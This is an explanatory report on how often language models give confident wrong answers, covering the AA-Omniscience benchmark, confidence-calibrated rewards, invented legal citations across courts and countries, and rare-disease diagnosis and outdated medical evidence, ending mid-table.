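Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper and the launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The other two are calculated from these, and the last excludes partly correct answers.

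| Model, November 2025 | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

When Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 gave an answer, each was wrong more than half the time. Haiku's hallucination rate was a third of GPT-5's because it gave far fewer answers. Its refusals are useful, since each may send the user to a better source, but they don't make the answers it does give more trustworthy.

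Very small models can also rank well. LFM3-1.7B has one of the three lowest hallucination rates on the current version of the test, at 8%. Models of that size recall few obscure facts, so it probably refuses most of the questions.

Because the denominator counts only wrong answers and abstentions, a model's hallucination rate can also rise when it learns a new fact. If a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9, its rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it then learns one of the nine missing facts and answers that question correctly, the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, although it makes no more errors.

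### From three positive scores to 67

Scores rose quickly after the launch, with Gemini 3 Pro reaching 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The gain came mostly from accuracy. Gemini's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than Grok 4's, but it must still have got around 40% of the questions wrong.

By September 2026, several models scored over 40. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 43 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 42. Astra answered more questions correctly than Argon (63% compared with 50%) but had a higher hallucination rate (51% compared with 15%).

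In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its methodology page, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected faulty ones, and added new ones. Version 1.1 also uses a different grading model. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

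With the new question set, Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, while Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a cautious model makes few real mistakes, so faulty questions and grading errors account for a larger share of the answers counted against it. Because the 4% comes from the new question set, it is not evidence that Google improved the model in October.

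The next table combines two Artificial Analysis sources, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The index is now called the net score. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published, rounded numbers and don't distinguish abstentions from partly correct answers.

| Model, version 1.1 | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
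|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 4% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% | 67 |

Unlike Claude 4.5 Haiku a year earlier, Argon often declines to answer but is reliable when it does answer. About 4% of the answers it commits to are wrong, compared with roughly 13% for Fable 5.2 and 21% for Opus 5.5. However, it gives no full answer to half of the questions. Fable 5.2 has much more knowledge and leads the benchmark, but when it lacks a fact, it still gives a wrong answer more often than not.

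Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If the same answers were scored with a penalty of 3 points per error instead of 1, Argon, Carbon and Fable 5.2 would all score between about 42 and 45. With a penalty of 9 points, Argon would score about 29 and Fable 5.2 about −29. The models might abstain more if the prompt specified the larger penalty.

Carbon's results also show that a developer or user can shift this balance without retraining the model, by changing its reasoning effort. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Longer reasoning may turn some abstentions into wrong answers, as earlier work on gpt-oss found. It may also turn others into right answers, which would raise the rate even if the number of wrong answers stayed the same.

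### Scores in law and health

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law and Grok 4 the highest in health. No model led in all six fields, so Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its results in the field they need.

The company's chart of domain results colours each model's score relative to the other models' scores in the same domain, so it can show which model does best on law but not whether models in general know less law than medicine. A model could also score well on law overall by answering questions about American and British cases correctly, and still invent the island's notice period, because too few questions cover small jurisdictions for such errors to lower its score much. Jackson and colleagues warn that the 600 public questions from the first version are too few for reliable results by domain.

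### Training a model to state its doubt

A model that either answers or refuses gives the user only two signals. It could instead answer "probably 30 days, but I'm only 30% sure", which would let a tenant use the answer as a lead to check. Developers can reward this directly during reinforcement learning. One simple rule pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared gap between that result and the stated confidence q. If the model's real chance of being right is p, its expected reward is:

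p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

For any probability p that the answer is right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p². A model with a 30% chance of being right about the notice period receives an average reward of 0.09 if it states 30% and about −0.33 if it states 95%. Under a reward for correct answers alone, both replies would average 0.30, so training would not favor the honest one. The rule doesn't encourage deliberately bad answers either, because p² increases with the chance of being right.

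The formula shows what the reward favours, but it doesn't show what a model will learn. To state 30% confidence, the model needs an internal signal of uncertainty. Probes on small models often detected such a signal for obscure facts, but training on many pages about 30-day periods may leave a model without one.

Models trained to state their confidence may still misjudge it in unfamiliar fields. Training questions need known answers, so developers are likely to draw them from well-documented subjects. A model could learn to hedge about birthdays and minor footballers and still state another country's tenancy rule with 95% confidence. Probes trained on one set of questions usually did worse on another, and stated confidence could fail in the same way. A convincing test would leave whole fields, such as the law of several small jurisdictions, out of the confidence training and then measure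 calibration on those fields alone, because an average that included familiar subjects could hide the failure.

Other kinds of training can make models less likely to express doubt. Jung and Gonen cite earlier research in which models optimised for helpfulness answered questions that had no answer. They also cite *AbstentionBench*, a 2026 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. A developer who rewards honest confidence therefore has to check that later training doesn't undo the effect.

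### Forecasting accuracy for a whole field

A law firm deciding whether to use a model for an island's law would want to know how reliable it is before asking it any legal questions. The simplest way to find out is to ask the model how many of 200 questions about the island's statutes it would answer correctly. PhantomBench and AA-Omniscience both measure what a model does with one question at a time, and neither includes such a forecast.

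A model could predict its accuracy across a field even when its confidence in single answers is unreliable. It may give "30 days" with high confidence because that answer is so common, and still have learned that small islands have little law online and that chatbots often get it wrong. It could then predict low accuracy for the field while being overconfident about each question. But the prediction may only repeat what people write about chatbots in general, in which case it would not reflect the model's own training data or distinguish one island from another.

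Checking a model's forecast of its own accuracy requires little more than an answer key. If the model predicts 140 correct answers out of 200 and gets 20, it has overestimated its accuracy by 60 percentage points, far more than chance could explain. The same model should also make forecasts for well-documented fields, to test whether its forecasts differ where its accuracy does. A model that predicted 50% for everything would look well calibrated on average if it got 90% right on English contract law and 10% right on the island's statutes, but its forecasts wouldn't show which subject it knew better.

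PhantomBench gives a reason to be wary of even accurate forecasts like these. Gemini 3.6 Flash usually expressed doubt when asked whether an invented term existed, but often defined the term when asked what it meant. Similarly, a model could correctly predict that it has little knowledge of the island's law and still answer the tenant's next question without expressing any uncertainty.

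## Law: how error rates vary by court and place

Law is one of the best-documented fields for confident errors, partly because researchers can check answers against official texts. In *Large Legal Fictions*, the first large study of invented case law, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 about real decisions of the US federal courts. These models are now long out of date, but the researchers chose cases at random instead of picking famous ones, so the results still help to show where errors concentrate.

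### Three levels of US federal court

Federal trials take place in 94 district courts. Thirteen courts of appeals, most of which cover a region called a circuit, review the district courts' decisions, and the Supreme Court is the final court of appeal. Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 cases from each level and wrote 14 kinds of question about them. The models answered more than 800,000 queries in all.

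The researchers had an answer key for nine kinds of question, such as who wrote the opinion. They had none for the other five, such as what a case's central holding is (the legal rule it stands for), so they asked each of these questions twice, with some randomness. They counted a hallucination if GPT-4 judged that the two answers contradicted each other. This gives a minimum rate, because two answers can agree and both be wrong.

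On questions with an answer key, the share of all answers that were hallucinations ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, with abstentions counted as correct answers. Across these questions combined, the models made errors least often on Supreme Court cases and most often on district court cases. The table gives GPT-4's rates for some of the tasks.

| Task | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
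|---|---|---|---|
| Name the court | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Name the opinion's author | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| State the central holding (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |
| Give the case's citation | 69% | 47% | 27% |

Error rates differ most clearly between the Supreme Court and the lower courts. In three of the five rows, GPT-4 did slightly worse on the courts of appeals than on the district courts.

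The first row exaggerates the pattern. Each question included the case's citation, which names the series of volumes that printed the decision. One series contains only Supreme Court cases, so a citation to it identifies the court. A citation to the district court series leaves 94 possible courts.

The last row shows the opposite pattern, but GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised district court citations better than Supreme Court ones. It may have abstained more often on obscure cases. It probably did something similar when the researchers asked for a quotation without first giving examples. Its error rate there was 31% for the Supreme Court and 0.1% for the lower courts, which is hard to believe unless it was declining to quote the lower courts. However, Dahl and colleagues say abstentions were generally rare, so the citation result is still hard to explain.

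A comparison within the Supreme Court avoids most of these problems, because the court and the questions stay the same. Dahl and colleagues ranked its cases by how central they are in the network of citations between cases. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply once a case was in roughly the top tenth. The models also did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest ones. This fits the earlier evidence that recall depends on how often a fact appears in training text. American case law is in the public domain, and developers are known to have trained on it. Most of these cases were therefore probably in the training text, but the less cited ones appeared there less often.

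Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and well on the circuits that include New York, Pennsylvania and Maine. They tended to do worse on circuits in the middle of the country. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, even though lawyers generally consider it the most influential.

### False premises and overconfidence

People researching a legal problem often have mistaken ideas about the law. Dahl and colleagues simulated such mistakes by asking for details of a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, and for the year the Supreme Court overruled a case it had never overruled. GPT-4 answered as if the dissent were real in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases, and gave a year for the nonexistent overruling 53% of the time.

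Llama 2 almost never accepted a false premise, but often only because it denied that the case or judge existed. When the prompt included worked examples, it also denied the existence of every real case it was asked about. A model can pass this kind of test, like PhantomBench's test of invented terms, by rejecting everything it is asked about.

To measure confidence, the researchers sampled ten answers and counted how many agreed with the model's default answer. All four models were overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. PaLM 2 was much less accurate than GPT-4 but better calibrated, because its made-up answers varied more between samples. It got almost every appeals court citation wrong, with a calibration error of 0.01 or less, and repeated sampling would have exposed many of those answers. GPT-4 made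 fewer errors but was more likely to repeat them.

### Newer models on similar tasks

Much of the improvement since then depends on who chooses the cases. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 citations in the resulting documents. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were hallucinated, meaning the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

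These rates are far below 58% because a model drafting a document can limit its citations to cases it recalls well. GPT-3.5 mostly did, since half of the cases it cited had been cited over 500 times. GPT-4o cited less prominent cases, with a median as low as 105 citations, but still made fewer errors. The later rise in errors is therefore hard to attribute to more obscure cases alone.

Models score much worse when they have to recall particular cases. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) gave 21 models a description of the legal situation in a real US opinion and asked for the authorities that the court had cited. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 6.8 out of 100. A real and relevant case gets no points if the opinion did not cite it, so a low score does not necessarily mean a high rate of invention.

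For 20 of the 21 models, at least 94% of low-scoring answers named a specific case or citation instead of expressing doubt. Telling Llama 3.1 8B not to guess cut this share from 100% to 63% on the citation tasks, but the same instruction hardly changed the share for Mistral 7B. Neither model gave more correct citations when told not to guess.

Newer models also still choose an authority when none of the options is right. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on 5,314 passages from US opinions in which a court cites a case and summarises its holding. The summary was removed, and the models had to pick it from a list or answer "none of these". For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right summary in the list with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a summary in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini)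 of these passages. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But it also wrongly answered "none of these" on 26% of the passages whose list included the right summary, compared with under 8% for each of the text-generating models.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on Dahl's questions. Scores on AA-Omniscience, which includes law, have risen so much since 2025 that these models would probably do far better than GPT-4 did. Demir's text generators were mostly small, cheap models run on their lowest reasoning settings.

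### The same problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) compares places using people's legal problems, because countries' statute books differ too much in size and subject for random samples of laws to make a fair comparison. The researchers took 100 posts from a Reddit legal advice forum, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic. They rewrote each post as a short scenario with a question and removed clues to the place, such as "DMV", the American office that licenses drivers. In one scenario, a tenant was still waiting for a deposit 45 days after moving out.

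The researchers then set each scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and gave all three versions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the leading chatbot models of late 2024. Each model had to answer the question, cite a specific section of a law, and summarise that section. The researchers asked each question ten times and kept the most common response, which left 900 answers.

Two qualified lawyers looked up the cited sections. They called an error minor if the summary was right in most essential respects, for example if the reference was one subsection out, and major otherwise. Both lawyers labelled about a quarter of the answers, and their agreement was reasonable (Cohen's kappa of 0.66).

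The table gives the share of answers with any error, with major errors in brackets.

| Place | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% (25%) | 43% (13%) | 48% (34%) | 45% (24%) |
| London | 57% (36%) | 58% (40%) | 49% (36%) | 55% (37%) |
| Sydney | 65% (46%) | 55% (38%) | 63% (54%) | 61% (46%) |

The denominators include 86 answers in which the model said no written law applied. Gemini gave 75 of these, which lowers its error rate. Among answers that cited a law, Gemini was wrong 71% of the time, Claude 56% and GPT-4o 54%. Counted this way, the rates for the three cities rise to 50%, 61% and 68%.

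The models clearly did better on Los Angeles than on Sydney. The difference between London and Sydney is less certain. The difference in errors of any kind is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4, and GPT-4o did slightly better on Sydney than on London. These standard errors are only approximate, because they treat the 900 answers as independent although they all come from the same 100 scenarios.

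Only 0.5% of the models' answers cited a law that did not exist. In most errors, the statute was real, but either the cited section did not exist or the model described it wrongly. When asked what happens in Sydney if a defendant flees before the final court date, one model answered that the court could issue an arrest warrant, and cited a section of a New South Wales act on the administration of sentences. That section is about offenders who want to challenge the loss of their parole, but a reader who checked only that the act existed would have missed the error.

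The error rate was lower when more of the ten responses matched word for word, with a rank correlation of −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for major ones. The correlation seems to compare average error rates at the ten possible levels of agreement, so even a strong correlation doesn't show how well agreement identifies a single wrong answer. For GPT-4o the correlation was only about −0.6.

### Two Australian statutes

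The best evidence for a coverage gap comes from comparing two laws that apply in Sydney. Employment there falls mainly under the Fair Work Act, a federal law that applies across Australia. Tenancies fall under the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, a state with about 8 million people. The models made an error in 39% of the 33 answers that cited the Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act.

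This is about the closest available evidence to the case of the tenant on the small island. All the questions named the city, so the errors can't be explained by models assuming a jurisdiction when none is given. The models usually identified the right kind of law but misreported its contents. Curran and colleagues did not check whether the wrong summaries matched the rules of other Australian states, so it is unclear whether the models were substituting one place's law for another's, as they did in CrossLex.

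The same pattern appears across subjects. The table gives the share of answers with any error.

| Subject | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |

Sydney did as well as Los Angeles on employment. It trailed most in housing and in crime and traffic, where state law dominates, and by less in family law, which is mostly federal in Australia.

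### Other explanations for the gap

Housing questions may be harder in general. Models did worst on them in all three cities, so part of the contrast between the two Australian acts is probably not specific to Australia. In the table, the error rate for housing was higher than for employment by 12 percentage points in Los Angeles, 13 in London and 37 in Sydney. If housing questions are inherently about 12 or 13 points harder, roughly 25 points of the Sydney gap remain unexplained. Each error rate is based on only 75 answers, so the standard error on that remainder is about 11 points, which makes it suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a difference specific to Australia.

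Californian law is also organised differently. The answers for Los Angeles cited 37 laws, against 62 for Sydney and 78 for London, and more than half of the Los Angeles answers cited the state's family, civil, labor or penal code. A model answering a question about Californian family law can guess "Family Code" and be right. This may explain some of Los Angeles's advantage. It does not explain why London had fewer errors than Sydney even though its answers cited more laws, or why the models easily found the Residential Tenancies Act, a single statute.

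Legislatures also amend statutes. The lawyers compared each summary with the law as it stood online, so a model that had correctly learned an older version would count as wrong. In the deposit scenario, one model gave California's 21-day limit correctly but cited subsection (g) when the rule was in (h), as you would expect if the legislature had inserted a subsection after the model's training text was written. Curran and colleagues did not check the answers against the versions in force at each model's training cutoff, which would have separated outdated answers from invented ones.

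The scenarios could favour Los Angeles. The posts probably came mostly from Americans, and removing local terms doesn't change which problems people have or how they think about them. The original posts and their American replies may also have been in the training data.

Curran and colleagues suggest that larger jurisdictions have more text online, comparing California's 39 million people with the 8 million in New South Wales, but they do not claim to have found the cause. England has more people than California, yet London still had more errors, so population alone can't explain the differences. The amount written about each law would be a better measure, but nobody outside the companies can count that for these models. On this evidence, a coverage gap is the most plausible explanation for the tenancy errors, but a much weaker one for the overall ranking of the three cities.

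### Precedents in Japan

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) had models write answers to the exam's essay questions, and a law graduate checked the laws and precedents they mentioned. The models got 14.8% of the laws and 66.9% of the precedents wrong.

Textbooks, courts and law firms repeat the articles of a major code far more often than they mention most judgments, which could explain this difference. Precedents may also be harder to cite for reasons unrelated to training data. Without a matching test in another country, the result can't show that models know Japanese precedents less well than American ones.

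The newest of the three models the study compares, o3, did worst. With the prompt design that produced the fewest errors, it got 22.8% of its references wrong, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus.

Neither study covers a small jurisdiction. Japan is a large country with a large legal profession, and New South Wales has more people than many independent countries. If errors do increase as legal text becomes scarcer, the island's tenant should expect more errors than these studies found.

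### Invented authorities in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Other filings mix real and false details. Liu and colleagues describe *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, in which a lawyer cited a supposed Pennsylvania appeal using the database number of an unrelated New York case. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision for a rule about proving defamation that the decision does not contain.

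Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material, including a few where a court only suspected AI use. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Of the 2,203 cases it had in October, Demir counted 933 in which someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Searching for the case name alone would not catch these errors.

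The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Counts for recent quarters may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, but the drop looks too large for that to explain all of it. Charlotin mainly credits better models. Lawyers may also be checking more, but nobody can separate these causes using the database without knowing how many filings people write with AI, and that number is unknown.

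For the same reason, the database can't show which country's law models get wrong most often. Its coverage of the United States is strongest because American court records are easy to search. Counts from other countries use different rules. Law360 Canada, a legal news service, reported 111 Canadian decisions that flagged at least 211 non-existent cases between January 2024 and March 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached its total of 100 in October 2026 by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

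### Coverage gaps and unchecked use

A false citation reaches a judge only if a model produces it and nobody checks it first. Training data coverage affects whether the model produces it, but checking depends on people, and the records contain more information about them. According to Hicks, most decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, found that 90% of the law firms in the database up to October 2025 were solo practices or small firms. Liu and colleagues cite lawyers who told courts they had lacked time to check, and note that people without a lawyer often don't know that AI can invent cases.

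Most of the known filings are American, and American case law is widely available online, so these filings are weak evidence that training data lacks whole bodies of law. Individual cases can still be rare in a corpus with plenty of case law, as the results for obscure Supreme Court decisions suggest.

A person drafting a brief usually asks for a case that supports a particular argument, and sometimes no such case exists. More training text would not help then, and a model that picks the nearest option, as many did in Demir's test, will cite something anyway. A lawyer who looked up the citation and read the case would catch the error whatever its cause.

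Checking is harder where the law is difficult to find. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 legal databases to search and asked it to find errors in briefs, including errors they had planted and some that models had actually made. It caught 84% of them, but judging from its overall score, only about 41% of its warnings were correct. Some of its failures occurred because it could not freely access case law and page numbers. People who cannot afford a commercial database face the same obstacle. On the small island, a statute that exists only in print would also be missing from any free search the tenant could use to check the answer.

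## Medicine: rare diseases, outdated evidence and unsafe confidence

*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, which used Japan's national medical examination, reports that advanced models have close to textbook-level mastery of medicine. Rare diseases are harder for these models because fewer doctors have written about them. Medical conclusions also change, and the old advice stays online.

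### Diagnosing 2,000 patients

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how language models' diagnoses get worse as diseases get rarer. They drew 2,000 patients from Phenopacket Store, a collection of published cases. Each record lists the patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and the confirmed genetic diagnosis. The researchers gave the models only the findings and asked them to name five possible diseases in order and state their confidence in each.

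The researchers grouped the diagnoses by how common each disease is, using the rare-disease database Orphanet. "Ultra-rare" diseases have fewer than 10 cases per million people, and "less rare" diseases have at least 10. The table gives the share of patients for whom a system ranked the right disease first.

| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
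| Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B, a medical model | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Search of disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Jiang and colleagues tested eight small general and medical models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Seven got 33 to 41% of the less rare cases right, and none got more than 4.6% of the ultra-rare ones. Medical training did not reliably improve accuracy. OpenBioLLM-8B scored 3.6% on ultra-rare cases, one percentage point below the Llama model of the same size.

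DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, did much better on ultra-rare diseases but still missed about four in five. Reasoning helped less than the table suggests, because the model failed to return an answer for some of the harder cases when reasoning was on. On the 849 ultra-rare cases that it answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points.

Real patients may be harder to diagnose than these cases, because curators recorded the findings after doctors had made the diagnosis. When the researchers removed the most informative 30% of each patient's findings, the score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning on ultra-rare diseases fell from 18.6% to 5.6%.

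Doctors also struggle with rare diseases. In *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification*, physicians identified 26.3% of 152 cases from a Chinese repository, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 78.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is far above any in the table, which shows how much results depend on the choice of cases.

### The ceiling on selective accuracy

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide for deciding which of its diagnoses a hospital can accept and which cases should go to a specialist. The expected calibration error of Qwen2.5-VL 32B was 0.42 on less rare diseases and 0.73 on ultra-rare ones.

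However, the same model's stated confidence ranked its answers well. On ultra-rare cases, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.509 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same as guessing. A hospital could use a good ranking even if the percentages themselves were far too high, but the model gave very few right answers for the ranking to identify.

Let p be the share of all cases in which the model's first suggestion is right, and let c be the answer rate, the share of cases in which the hospital accepts that suggestion. Among N patients there are pN right suggestions and cN accepted ones. The accepted group can't contain more right suggestions than exist, or more than it has cases. Dividing the smaller of pN and cN by cN gives:

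accuracy on accepted cases ≤ min(1, p/c)

Llama 3.1 8B names the right disease first for 46 of every 1,000 patients with ultra-rare diseases (p = 4.6%). Suppose the hospital accepts only the 100 answers with the highest confidence (c = 10%). Even if the confidence score ranked every right answer above every wrong one, 54 of those 100 diagnoses would be wrong, an accuracy of 46%.

The limit applies to any confidence score that selects among a model's answers without changing them, including semantic entropy and probes. If the score accepts a fraction c of the answers, reaching an accuracy of t on those requires p, the fraction of all answers that are correct, to be at least t × c. For example, 50% accuracy at an answer rate of 10% requires p to be at least 5%, which none of the eight small models reached.

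The ceiling depends on what the hospital counts as success. If a specialist reads all five suggestions, p becomes the share of cases in which the right disease appears anywhere in the list. For Llama, p is then 8.4%, which raises the ceiling to 84%. Four of the eight small models could then reach the 50% target in principle.

Actual results were well below the ceiling. Llama's stated confidence varied so little that the group selected on that basis contained 92% of the ultra-rare cases, and only 5% of those answers were right.

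For the DeepSeek models, p is above 10%, so the ceiling at that answer rate is 100% and rules nothing out. Their stated confidence was also much more useful. Jiang and colleagues' figures imply that about 69 to 79% of the most confident tenth of their answers were right. That range assumes that ties in confidence are broken in the most favourable way, so a hospital would do worse.

### Rarity and exposure in training data

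These results look like a coverage gap, since people write less about diseases that few patients have, but part of the drop comes from a handful of well-known diseases in the less rare group. Across the whole collection, that group has 1,167 patients but only 81 diseases, and 405 of the patients have neurofibromatosis type 1. If each disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases falls from about 40% to about 10%, which is 2 to 6 times their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases instead of 9 to 25 times.

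Jiang and colleagues also tested whether exposure explains the remaining gap. They could not count how often each disease appears in the models' training data, so they used the number of patients with that disease in Phenopacket Store as a proxy. The accuracy gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases with the same number of patients was 0.151, almost the same as the 0.159 they found without this control. A second method, which paired diseases with similar numbers of patients, gave a gap of 0.169 but had only 13 pairs.

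The number of patients is probably a poor measure of exposure, so this is not strong evidence against a coverage gap as the main cause. Of two diseases with five patients each in the collection, one may also have a charity, hospital leaflets and a long Wikipedia article, while the other has only the original case reports. Jiang and colleagues say that their controls limit the exposure explanation without establishing a separate effect of rarity. They also cite RareArena, a 2026 benchmark in which accuracy did not decline with rarity and was linked to how often PubMed mentions a disease.

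They argue that the models fail to use evidence they have been given, because a simple search program did better with the same findings. That program, shown in the last row of the table, compares the patient's findings with a database of disease profiles and gives more weight to unusual findings. But the program can look up which findings go with each disease, while a language model has to have learned this in training, so the comparison is just as consistent with a coverage gap.

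The program's score is also uncertain because one curator entered 98.7% of the patient records and contributed to the disease profiles. When the researchers removed every profile entry that the patient's own source publication supported, the program's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases dropped from 25.6% to 5.2%, though this probably removed some legitimate knowledge as well. On 243 ultra-rare cases from three independent collections, the program got 23% right overall, with scores ranging from 0 to 54% by collection. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026) also found that traditional tools outperformed language models on 5,213 published cases.

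Other studies give mixed support to the idea that rarity itself is the cause. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined 15 studies in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* and found an average accuracy of 52.0% on RareBench, where 29% of the diseases are ultra-rare, and 21.7% on Phenopacket Store, where 53% are. But on a third benchmark, with about the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench, the best language models without added tools scored 16 to 20%, compared with 32 to 46% on RareBench. The third benchmark has one patient per disease, while RareBench often has several.

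The clearest sign in that review that training data affects accuracy comes from MINT, a model fine-tuned for diagnosis. It got 47.6% of cases right when the disease was in its fine-tuning data and 7.0% when it was not. The two groups of diseases may also differ in other ways, such as how well known they are. Nguyen and colleagues rated all the results in their review at high risk of bias, mostly because the test cases may have been in the models' training data. That would make the models look better than they are.

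The language of a question may affect diagnostic accuracy less than the disease does. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports similar accuracy across ten languages on 4,917 cases, although training text is mostly in English. This suggests that models can use medical knowledge learned in one language to answer in another.

### Taking the warning from another tool

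A hospital could also use the confidence of a traditional diagnostic program. Jiang and colleagues found that the usual signal, the score of the top-ranked disease, can mislead. They write a program's score for disease d and patient x as:

s(d, x) = b(x) + r(d, x)

Here b(x) is the part of the score that all diseases share for that patient, and r(d, x) is the part specific to the disease. A patient with many recorded findings may match every disease fairly well, which makes b(x) large. Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest removes b(x).

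Suppose a program scores one patient's two most likely diseases at 52 and 51, and another patient's at 20 and 12. Judged by the top score, the first patient's diagnosis looks more certain, even though the program barely separates the two diseases. But the margin between the top two scores is 1 point for the first patient and 8 for the second, so the second diagnosis looks more certain by that measure.

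They tested this on Exomiser, a program clinicians use to rank genes, giving it patients' findings but no DNA data. It ranked the right gene first in 13.3% of ultra-rare cases. Among the tenth of cases with the largest margins, it was right in 29.0%. Selecting cases by top score did not yield a useful tenth, because 228 cases tied.

The margin can't show whether the right disease is among the candidates. When the researchers hid some of the documents in a scientific search task, the margin was the worst of three signals for telling whether a relevant document remained. A disease missing from a program's database creates the same problem, since the program can still score one wrong disease much higher than another.

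The margin requirement also excluded all 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings in the tests with the researchers' own search program. Many people seeing a doctor for the first time would have equally few findings.

### Superseded conclusions

A model may also have learned a medical conclusion that was correct when it was written but is now out of date. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) studied this problem using reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that combines the evidence on medical questions and updates many of its reviews. In 2011, for example, a Cochrane review concluded that doctors needed larger trials to know whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. The 2019 update found that the antibiotics may help, though the benefit may be small.

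The researchers used GPT-4o mini to turn 16,501 review abstracts from 2000 to early 2024 into questions. Each question has one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. Two annotators checked the verdicts for all 512.

Eight models answered without looking anything up. The table shows how well some of their answers on the 512 questions match the newest verdict and the most recent verdict that differed from it. The F1 score combines the share of a model's verdicts of each type that are right with the share of all verdicts of that type that it finds.

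| Model | F1 against old verdict | F1 against newest verdict | Answers matching old verdict |
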